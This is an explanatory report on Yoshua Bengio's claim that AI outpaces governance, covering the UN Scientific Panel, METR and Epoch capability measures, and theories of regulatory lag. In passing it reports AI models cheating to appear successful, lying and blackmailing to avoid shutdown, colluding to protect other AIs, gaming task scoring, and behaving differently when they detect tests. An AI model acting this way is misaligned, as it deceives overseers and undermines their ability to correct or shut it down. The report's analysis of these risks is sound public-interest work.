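# Yoshua Bengio's claim that AI is outpacing governments' ability to govern it

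## What Bengio said in Geneva, and in what setting

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and professor at the Université de Montréal whose research helped make today's AI possible. In July 2026, at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, he gave a 13-minute interview to GZERO Media, an outlet that covers international politics. GZERO published it on 15 July under the headline "AI is moving faster than our ability to govern it". Bengio argued that companies are building increasingly capable machines without knowing how to make them pursue the goals people give them. He wanted developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and the United States and China to agree on limits.

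In this debate, AI governance means everything that shapes how people build and use AI, including laws, regulators, technical standards, company policies and treaties. Bengio is mostly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. Many of these models now work as AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, and most of what Bengio said in Geneva depends on that.

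### Bengio and his change of mind

His standing comes from his work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Engineers train a large network of simple mathematical units on data instead of writing rules for its behavior. For this work he shared the 2018 Turing Award, among the highest honors in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun (Fortune, 2023). He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Shaun Raviv, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), called him the most cited scientist alive.

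Bengio (2026) wrote in an open letter of 8 October 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, that for a long time he had played down colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix. He called this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed his mind by showing him that the field was much closer than he had assumed to systems nobody knew how to control. In March 2023 he was one of more than 1,000 experts who signed a letter calling for a six-month halt to advanced AI research. Two months later he told the Financial Times that the race between companies was turning into "a vicious circle".

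Bengio has since expressed optimism as well as alarm. In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier and had not known how anyone could fix the problem, but that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". The reason was technical work at LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025, which is trying to build an AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. He admitted to Goldman that few of the people who worry about catastrophic risk share his confidence.

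By October, Bengio was hopeful about the science but pessimistic about politics. In the letter, he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, and wrote that he did not believe "we are on track to see sufficient government regulation in time". He also wrote that he was more confident than ever of a path to AI that stays under human control, and that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. He tried to recruit his readers, telling them that they were the kind of people LawZero and similar groups lacked, and that these groups also lacked time. Five days later, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on an open letter that called for AI companies' security breaches to be made public, among other things.

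The three Turing laureates disagree about AI's risks. Hinton shares Bengio's alarm, while LeCun, as Goldman noted, does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. The prize is a good reason to listen to Bengio on how these systems work, but a weaker reason to accept his judgment of what governments can do.

### The UN Panel and the summit

Bengio came to Geneva both as a prominent critic and as chair of the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts. He also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

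The idea for the Panel came from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. Governments included it in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024, and the General Assembly created the Panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve in their personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly asked the Panel for one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and excluded military AI from the Panel's remit.

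Appointing the Panel's members was harder than creating it. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading AI companies, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday quoted a US diplomat who called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

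The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July. At the launch briefing, which the United Nations transcribed, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half, with figures that ran through May. She described the findings as the minimum on which all of them agreed. In a heading close to GZERO's headline, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that AI capabilities are "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". Nearly all of the six difficulties listed under that heading concern measurement. For instance, companies design the tests of their own systems, and models learn the answers to public tests or become too capable for them. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel observed that policymaking has not kept pace, that countries' rules diverge and sometimes contradict one another, and that few governments have the technical staff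 to follow developments.

It also described an "evidence dilemma." Policymakers need evidence to decide well, but research lags behind the technology, so a government that waits for firm findings may miss its chance to act.

Governments received the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly had scheduled it back-to-back with AI for Good, the annual summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. GZERO, which belongs to the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, filmed Bengio at the summit for Global Stage, a series it presents in partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft sells AI products and has invested heavily in OpenAI, but Bengio gave no visible sign of softening his remarks, and the one model he criticized by name was OpenAI's.

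### The interview

CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives his words in full for about the first seven minutes. For the remaining six, it gives only chapter titles, the host's questions and its own summary. This report's account of his remarks on testing, China and what governments should do first therefore relies on that summary, although he has made several of the same points on record elsewhere.

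The host first asked whether people were raising the wrong questions about AI safety or leaders were not listening to the right answers. Bengio blamed "mental blocks". He said that people shy away from ideas that sound like science fiction, even when these follow logically from the data. Machines are becoming smarter than humans in many ways, he said, and this is likely to continue, but working out what that means takes imagination. He added that many interests are at play and that citizens have only a superficial understanding of what could go wrong. This explanation of slow government is psychological, while the more common one is that legislatures and agencies move slowly whatever their members believe. If Bengio is right, informing the public and ministers better would close a good part of the gap, but if the institutions themselves are slow, governments could still act too late.

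Bengio then addressed a layperson's doubt about how something that people made from human data could ever exist without us. He contrasted programming with training. A human decides every line of code in an ordinary program, but developers train an AI system more as one trains an animal or shapes the growth of a plant, and often they do not get what they wanted. "It's like we're training a baby tiger", he said, and nobody knows whether it will grow up gentle or with interests different from ours. The comparison explains the method well but is less useful for judging how likely each outcome is, because everyone knows what adult tigers are like and the image therefore suggests an answer to a question that Bengio left open.

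The host asked whether the tiger feeds itself. Bengio said no and turned to goals. He said that goal-seeking AI systems have existed in research for decades, but that they now have a great deal of knowledge and skill and can reason. Companies want systems that can take over whole tasks from people, which requires autonomy, planning and goals. But, he said, neither the companies nor the scientists know how to make sure that a system's goals are the ones people asked for. As an example, he cited a recent evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and said the model had cheated more than any earlier AI to look successful.

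In the same answer, Bengio said that AI is changing children, jobs and the economy, and that people are falling in love with it. He described its spread as "a really global experiment on people" and on democracy, and said that companies hardly consider the effect on information integrity (the public's ability to get accurate information and to tell it from falsehood) when they design and deploy their systems.

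The host then asked how one would know that a helpful tool had become nefarious. Bengio conceded that there is no good way yet to tell. In some experiments, he said, AIs will cheat, lie and blackmail so that people do not shut them down, and more recently they have done such things to protect other AIs, a "natural collusion" that should raise alarm bells. The UN Panel likewise placed the shutdown cases in laboratory settings. Words like "lie" and "blackmail" describe what the systems did in those tests, without establishing whether anything like a wish to survive lay behind it or how often it would happen in ordinary use.

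Bengio's answer on guardrails, which he called simple, was that developers must demonstrate to the government or to independent scientists that their systems will be safe before they do something that could harm people. Societies already require this for planes, meat, cars and drugs, and he saw no conflict with innovation, since all of these are products of innovation.

The host objected that an airplane's operating system is not going to start replicating itself. According to CEOInterviews' summary of this part of the interview, Bengio replied by calling for developers to demonstrate safety instead of relying on tests that AIs can fake. The Panel calls the underlying problem evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Unlike an airplane wing, a model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it, and the result is then a poor guide to how the model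 will behave in use.

According to the same summary, he then said that the United States and China both have an interest in keeping third parties from turning AI into a weapon, and he compared a possible agreement to those on nuclear arms. He has explained his reasoning in other interviews. In CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, an excerpt from a Bloomberg podcast, he described someone in one country using a dangerous model designed in another to attack a third. In CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation*, also from Bloomberg, he proposed that companies in both countries check their models for the most pressing dangers, cyberattacks for now and later perhaps biological weapons, and hold back any that would allow such uses. Such an agreement would cover misuse by outsiders but would not by itself slow the race between the two countries or limit their armed forces'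 use of AI.

Finally, the host asked for the one recommendation from Bengio's panel that governments should take to heart. By the site's account, Bengio answered that they should "wake up" and take the risks seriously. The Panel, however, makes no recommendations. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked on 1 July why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, Bengio declined to answer on the merits. He explained that truth and preferences are different kinds of things and that mixing them distorts the truth. In Geneva he did take a position on what developers should have to prove, but he was speaking for himself and not for the Panel's 40 signatories.

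### Whose words are they?

GZERO Media titled its interview *Yoshua Bengio: AI is moving faster than our ability to govern it*, but that sentence does not occur in the part of the conversation that CEOInterviews transcribes word for word. Two weeks earlier, Bengio had made a similar claim in his own words in the press release with which the United Nations (2026) launched the Panel's report: "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". His version is broader because it includes scientific understanding. It is also a little milder about governments, because a government can be slow to adapt to a technology and still have some power over it. Before the Dialogue, he was blunter with Kawamori, saying in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, "We don't have the right national or even international governance tools".

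GZERO also wrote the list of four challenges that usually accompanies the headline: reliability, cybersecurity, economic disruption and information integrity. Bengio raises three of them in his own words in the first seven minutes. He doesn't mention cybersecurity there, though he had raised it at the launch on 1 July, and the later talk of AI as a weapon comes close to it. The list omits other concerns he stressed, above all the effects on children and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. It also omits the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, which he brought up repeatedly on 1 July. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he complained that this issue gets less attention than it deserves.

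### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the case has four premises and two conclusions.

1. AI capabilities are growing fast.
2. Governments adapt slowly.
3. Developers cannot ensure that their systems pursue the intended goals, and tests cannot settle whether they do.
4. Serious harms follow in four areas: reliability, cybersecurity, the economy and information integrity.
5. So developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it.
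6. And states, above all the United States and China, have to cooperate, because a system from one country can do damage in another.

Bengio is less certain of the opening premise than the headline suggests. At the launch he told reporters that many scenarios are plausible. Companies' progress could stall within a month, though he knew of no evidence that it had, or it could speed up as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. He called himself agnostic about how soon that speed-up could happen. He argued that societies are unprepared for the fast scenario and that governments should choose policies that work in all the plausible scenarios. On that reading, a slowdown in AI would not refute him. A critic would have to show that the fast scenario is too unlikely to be worth preparing for, or that preparing for it would do more harm than good.

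Not all the harms in step 4 come from the failure in step 3. An unreliable agent that cheats on its task is poorly aligned, but a model that writes malicious code or propaganda at a user's request is doing what it was told, and a perfectly obedient system could still put people out of work. Bengio allowed for part of this on 1 July, when he said that AI might cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Harms that don't come from misalignment limit what his remedy can do, because even proof that a system follows instructions and refuses dangerous ones would not show how it affects wages.

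Steps 3 and 5 are also somewhat in tension. If a model can recognize a test and behave well for it, passing tests cannot count as proof of safety, and Bengio's comparison with drugs and planes becomes harder to apply, since regulators in both fields rely heavily on trials. He would need another kind of evidence, which might come from examining how the model arrives at its answers internally, or from a design that makes hidden goals unlikely from the start, the approach he is pursuing at LawZero. Until one of these works, a strict rule that developers must prove safety first could amount to a ban on the most capable systems. Some people would welcome a ban, but Bengio did not present the idea to GZERO as one.

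Both conclusions depend on capacities that Bengio finds missing in governments. An approval system needs officials who can judge the evidence that companies bring them, and a treaty needs governments that can check on one another. He could reply that governments built these capacities for aviation and medicines once they took the dangers seriously, which is presumably why his advice in Geneva was to wake up rather than to pass a particular law. In his October letter, he seems to have stopped counting on that happening in time.

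## How fast AI capabilities are growing

Bengio's opening premise is that AI capabilities are growing fast. The UN Panel supported it in July with two measures: the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Progress on both sped up during 2024. Neither measures AI's effects on the world, so how far they support Bengio depends on what goes into them.

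### The time horizon

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what high scores on benchmarks, the standard AI tests, meant for real work.

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its hundred-odd tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple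 way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t = h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR uses the same fitted curve to calculate an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares agents with people who are new to a project. Someone who already knew the project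 would need less time, so a "two-hour task" is closer to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

When a quantity doubles every d months, its size after m months is

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

where H₀ is the size at the start. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave d as 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. That looks like a modest change, but the first figure means growth of about 3.5 times a year and the second about 6.1 times. Over two years, which is not long for a law, the gap widens to 12 times against 37.

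The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks and models are included in the fit. METR's original data gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Its current fit for models since 2023 gives about 129 days, or just over four months, with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Estimates of the 2024 speed-up also vary. The Panel called it "almost 50%", while Epoch AI, whose analysis the Panel adapted, put it at 40%, and the two doubling times imply about 43%. These differences matter little, since even at the slowest rate the horizon more than triples in a year.

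The long tasks are a bigger problem. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Even with its enlarged set of tasks, the upper end of its range for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, because agents can exploit the scoring instead of doing the work.

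### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because models soon answer nearly all of its questions correctly. The Panel's examples show how quickly scores rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

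Epoch gets around the problem by combining roughly 40 benchmarks into one scale. Models have been tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI explained at the launch that a benchmark is difficult if capable models score badly on it, and a model is capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks. Exam boards use a similar method to compare students who took different exams. Old benchmarks can be replaced with new ones because models tested on both link them to the same scale.

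Epoch sets the index's scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, only the differences between scores are therefore meaningful, and older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the scale. The Panel reported that the top score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after it. At the later rate, the top score would rise 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, in about 16 months.

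In September 2026, Epoch AI divided the data by type of model instead of by date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first of them in September 2024, while other models had advanced by 6 points a year. The speed-up of 2024 therefore appears to come from a particular change in how companies train models, mainly greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Gains from such a change could run out, but they had not by September 2026.

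Whether AI progress is "accelerating" also depends on how the index is scaled. Epoch's statistical model determines the spacing between points, so a point near the top need not represent the same amount of ability as a point near the bottom. The claim that AI is advancing "twice as fast" therefore means that it gains twice as many points a year on a scale that could reasonably have been different. The time horizon has natural units, hours of human work, but it covers a much narrower range of tasks. The two measures corroborate each other less than they seem to, since both rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, which are also the problems that companies can most easily train models to solve.

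### Where the measures stand in late 2026

Epoch AI's September trend line projected a top score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range that reached 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. At 14 points a year, 174 is about five months ahead of the trend line. Because the score is at the top of Epoch's 90% range, it is only weak evidence of a second acceleration, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled.

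The time horizon has fared worse as a measure because models now exceed the range it can reliably cover. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In May it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon had kept doubling every 4.6 months from February, it would have reached about 47 hours by November, which METR's standard tasks could neither confirm nor refute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. This is close to the Panel's complaint in July, and it makes Bengio's premise more plausible but harder to quantify.

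### AI that speeds up AI research

In July, Bengio called himself agnostic about how soon AI might speed up its own development. Better evidence came in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main conclusion was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

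Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life".

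These estimates are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so it is uncertain how well it applies to messier work.

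Readers can't settle the matter for themselves, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other developers. The acceleration is also harder to see from outside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that the data on Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A government without access to that data would have been left with the less worrying interpretation, that progress had jumped once and not accelerated.

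In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, in its amended S-1 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and that current models alone had not shown that the threshold was met.

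OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the rise could reflect better delegation, because researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may have shifted as they learned what agents do well.

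Google DeepMind disagreed, at least at first. The company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. Some weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's top executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements could both be true if AI now produces much of the progress that used to come from other sources, without speeding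 up progress overall. The company's view may also have changed, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken less carefully in an interview than the company would write in a technical report.

Google's October finding is less odd than it sounds, because faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. This point was central to a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa. If researchers must spend half their time on work other than coding, such as deciding what to try, even instant coding would at most double their output. Reported time savings can also mislead, because people with a fast assistant take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before. For this reason, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value in a survey of AI users.

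It is still unclear how far the acceleration can go. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed without a matching rise in computing power refutes economists who expected severe bottlenecks right away. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, however many they have. He therefore now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only somewhat more likely that a runaway acceleration would follow.

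### The case that adoption sets the pace

Someone can accept these measurements and still doubt that governments are running out of time, which is roughly the view Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organizations have to change before AI has its main effects, and that how soon those effects arrive will depend more on this change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks.

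The UN Panel's own report offers some support for this argument. It describes a chain from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes, with costs and resistance along the way. Electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. Computers followed a similar path.

METR's own results support the point about open-ended work. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR graded the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's chart can't support the conclusion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes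 how researchers, engineers and businesspeople post screenshots of the chart with that suggestion, sometimes stated outright.

By some standards, though, adoption has been fast. The web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, according to the Panel, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Usage in the global South lags far behind. The leading AI companies' annualized revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Revenue is better evidence than user counts because customers who pay that much presumably find the product useful, but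 it does not show that they have reorganized their work around it.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the general public were furthest off. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

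Specialists in AI risk made the same mistake. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Eighteen months of a boom is a short record, and people who were too cautious during it could turn out to be too bold about what comes next. Still, the revenue forecast was partly a forecast about adoption, and the cautious forecasters were wrong about that too. Kapoor and his co-authors could answer that their claim is about deeper changes in how organizations work, which revenue and benchmark scores are not enough to judge.

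### Capability, release and adoption

Slow adoption gives governments more time to respond to some harms than to others. Adoption matters most for large-scale job losses, which require many employers to change how they work. It happens in public and usually takes years, so officials have a chance to watch and respond. Chatbots are an exception, because a billion people have already adopted them.

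For crimes such as hacking, the speed of release matters more, because an attacker needs access to a capable model and does not have to wait for companies to retrain their staff. In Epoch's data, 13 reasoning models set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. Competitors follow quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, slightly above the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March. A country that held back its own companies might gain only a few months before similar abilities arrived from elsewhere.

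AI capabilities matter even before release when developers use their own models. Anthropic's researchers work with models that the public does not have, and the acceleration METR reported took place inside the company. A rule that takes effect only when a product goes on sale would not cover that use. Officials who base their timetable on how quickly AI is adopted might have years to prepare a labor policy, but they would have weeks between one record-setting model and the next to prepare for cyberattacks. They might not know that anything had changed in AI research inside the companies.

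## Why rules tend to trail technology

Fast progress in AI is a problem for governments only if they respond more slowly, and Bengio's next premise is that they do. The delay between a change in AI and an effective public response is the governance lag. Suppose a company starts using a new kind of system at time t₀. Officials learn what it can do at t₁, a rule that fits it takes effect at t₂, and some authority becomes able to apply the rule at t₃. The total delay is then

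t₃ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂)

The brackets stand for the lags in knowledge, rules and enforcement, in that order. Any of them can be zero. For example, fraud was already a crime before people used chatbots to commit it, so the police did not have to wait for a new law.

### Knowledge, rules and enforcement

Officials' knowledge lags partly because they depend on companies for information about training data and test results. Filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of the review that Bengio chairs. But companies usually limit what they publish about their data, sometimes for good reasons such as security, so officials often can't tell whether a given model's data was filtered. The Independent International Scientific Panel on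 AI also found that government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share.

Rules can fall behind technology even after lawmakers have acted. Some governments require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on a question. A model can therefore become more capable than lawmakers expected while staying below their threshold.

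Liability law shows how enforcement can lag even where a law already applies. A person harmed by an AI agent can sue under tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for wrongs. To win, they may have to trace the harm to a particular choice by the developer of the model, the firm that built an application on it, or the business that used it. Much of the evidence is in those companies' private records, so the victim may be unable to prove their case.

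These delays need different remedies. Disclosure helps with knowledge, legislation with rules, and staff and legal powers with enforcement. Passing laws faster would shorten only the delay in rules.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave the classic explanation of why control comes late. He thought that people can rarely foresee a technology's harms while they are still able to change it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage that Adam Thierer quotes in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

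A technology becomes hard to control because people build their lives and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the loss of control to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continued use. The dilemma would remain even if a parliament could pass a law overnight. In the early years it would not know what to pass, and later it would struggle to undo what everyone had come to rely on.

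Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that scholars cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. His answer to the dilemma was to make decisions that people can correct later, by keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialized, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI is close to the opposite. A small number of very costly models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, are even harder to correct because nobody can recall them after release.

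### The pacing problem

Writers on technology law often call this lag the "pacing problem". Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", a gap he mostly welcomed. But his slogan doesn't explain why legal systems change so slowly.

In his chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Gary Marchant argued that rules trail technology because the legal framework is based on a static view of society, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower in recent decades. One of his examples is American air pollution law. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to update its ozone standard periodically, but in the same statute it tied the requirements for meeting the standard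 to the existing version and made no allowance for a new one. Congress could have foreseen this problem without predicting any new technology, because the statute itself required the updates.

Marchant's remedies include sunset clauses (which make a law expire unless lawmakers renew it), compulsory reviews, faster rule-making and broad principles in place of detailed instructions. These would mostly help with the lag in rules; a sunset clause, for example, wouldn't help officials learn what a company's unreleased model can do.

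### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is a newer idea, developed for AI. Waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in the science and to information that companies hold and governments don't. They add that competition between companies and poor coordination between institutions would still be problems if the evidence were available.

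The idea has spread quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took it from the first edition of the safety report, and the UN Panel put it at the center of its own report in July 2026. This repetition is weaker corroboration than it seems, because Bengio led both the safety report and the Panel, and the Panel cites the safety report's 2026 edition as its source for the dilemma.

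The safety report's dilemma also differs from Collingridge's, in which people can no longer easily change a technology by the time they understand it. The report's concern is that people may suffer harm while officials wait, even if officials could still step in afterwards. The Panel's wording, that it "might be too late" to decide once the evidence exists, is closer to Collingridge's view.

Collingridge also expected ignorance to shrink as a technology matured. With AI, ignorance keeps returning because a study of last year's models may not apply to this year's. In his account, everyone is ignorant at the start, but AI developers already know things that officials don't. A law requiring companies to share their test results would ease the evidence dilemma at once but do little about Collingridge's, which calls for systems that people can still withdraw or alter. The Panel judged the evidence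 dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and said it could be reduced by better tests, research into how models work internally and monitoring after release.

### What forty months means

The European Union's AI Act helps quantify the mismatch. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. If AI agents' time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(40/d) in that time. The last column below applies that growth to the 12-hour horizon METR estimated for a leading model from February 2026.

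| Doubling time | Growth in 40 months | A 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 52 times | 630 hours, or four months of full-time work |
| 4.6 months | about 415 times | 5,000 hours, or two and a half years |
| 4 months | 1,024 times | 12,300 hours, or six years |

The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast. The top row uses METR's original estimate and is roughly what happened while the EU negotiated. The bottom row would apply to a law proposed today, but only if the current pace lasted until 2030.

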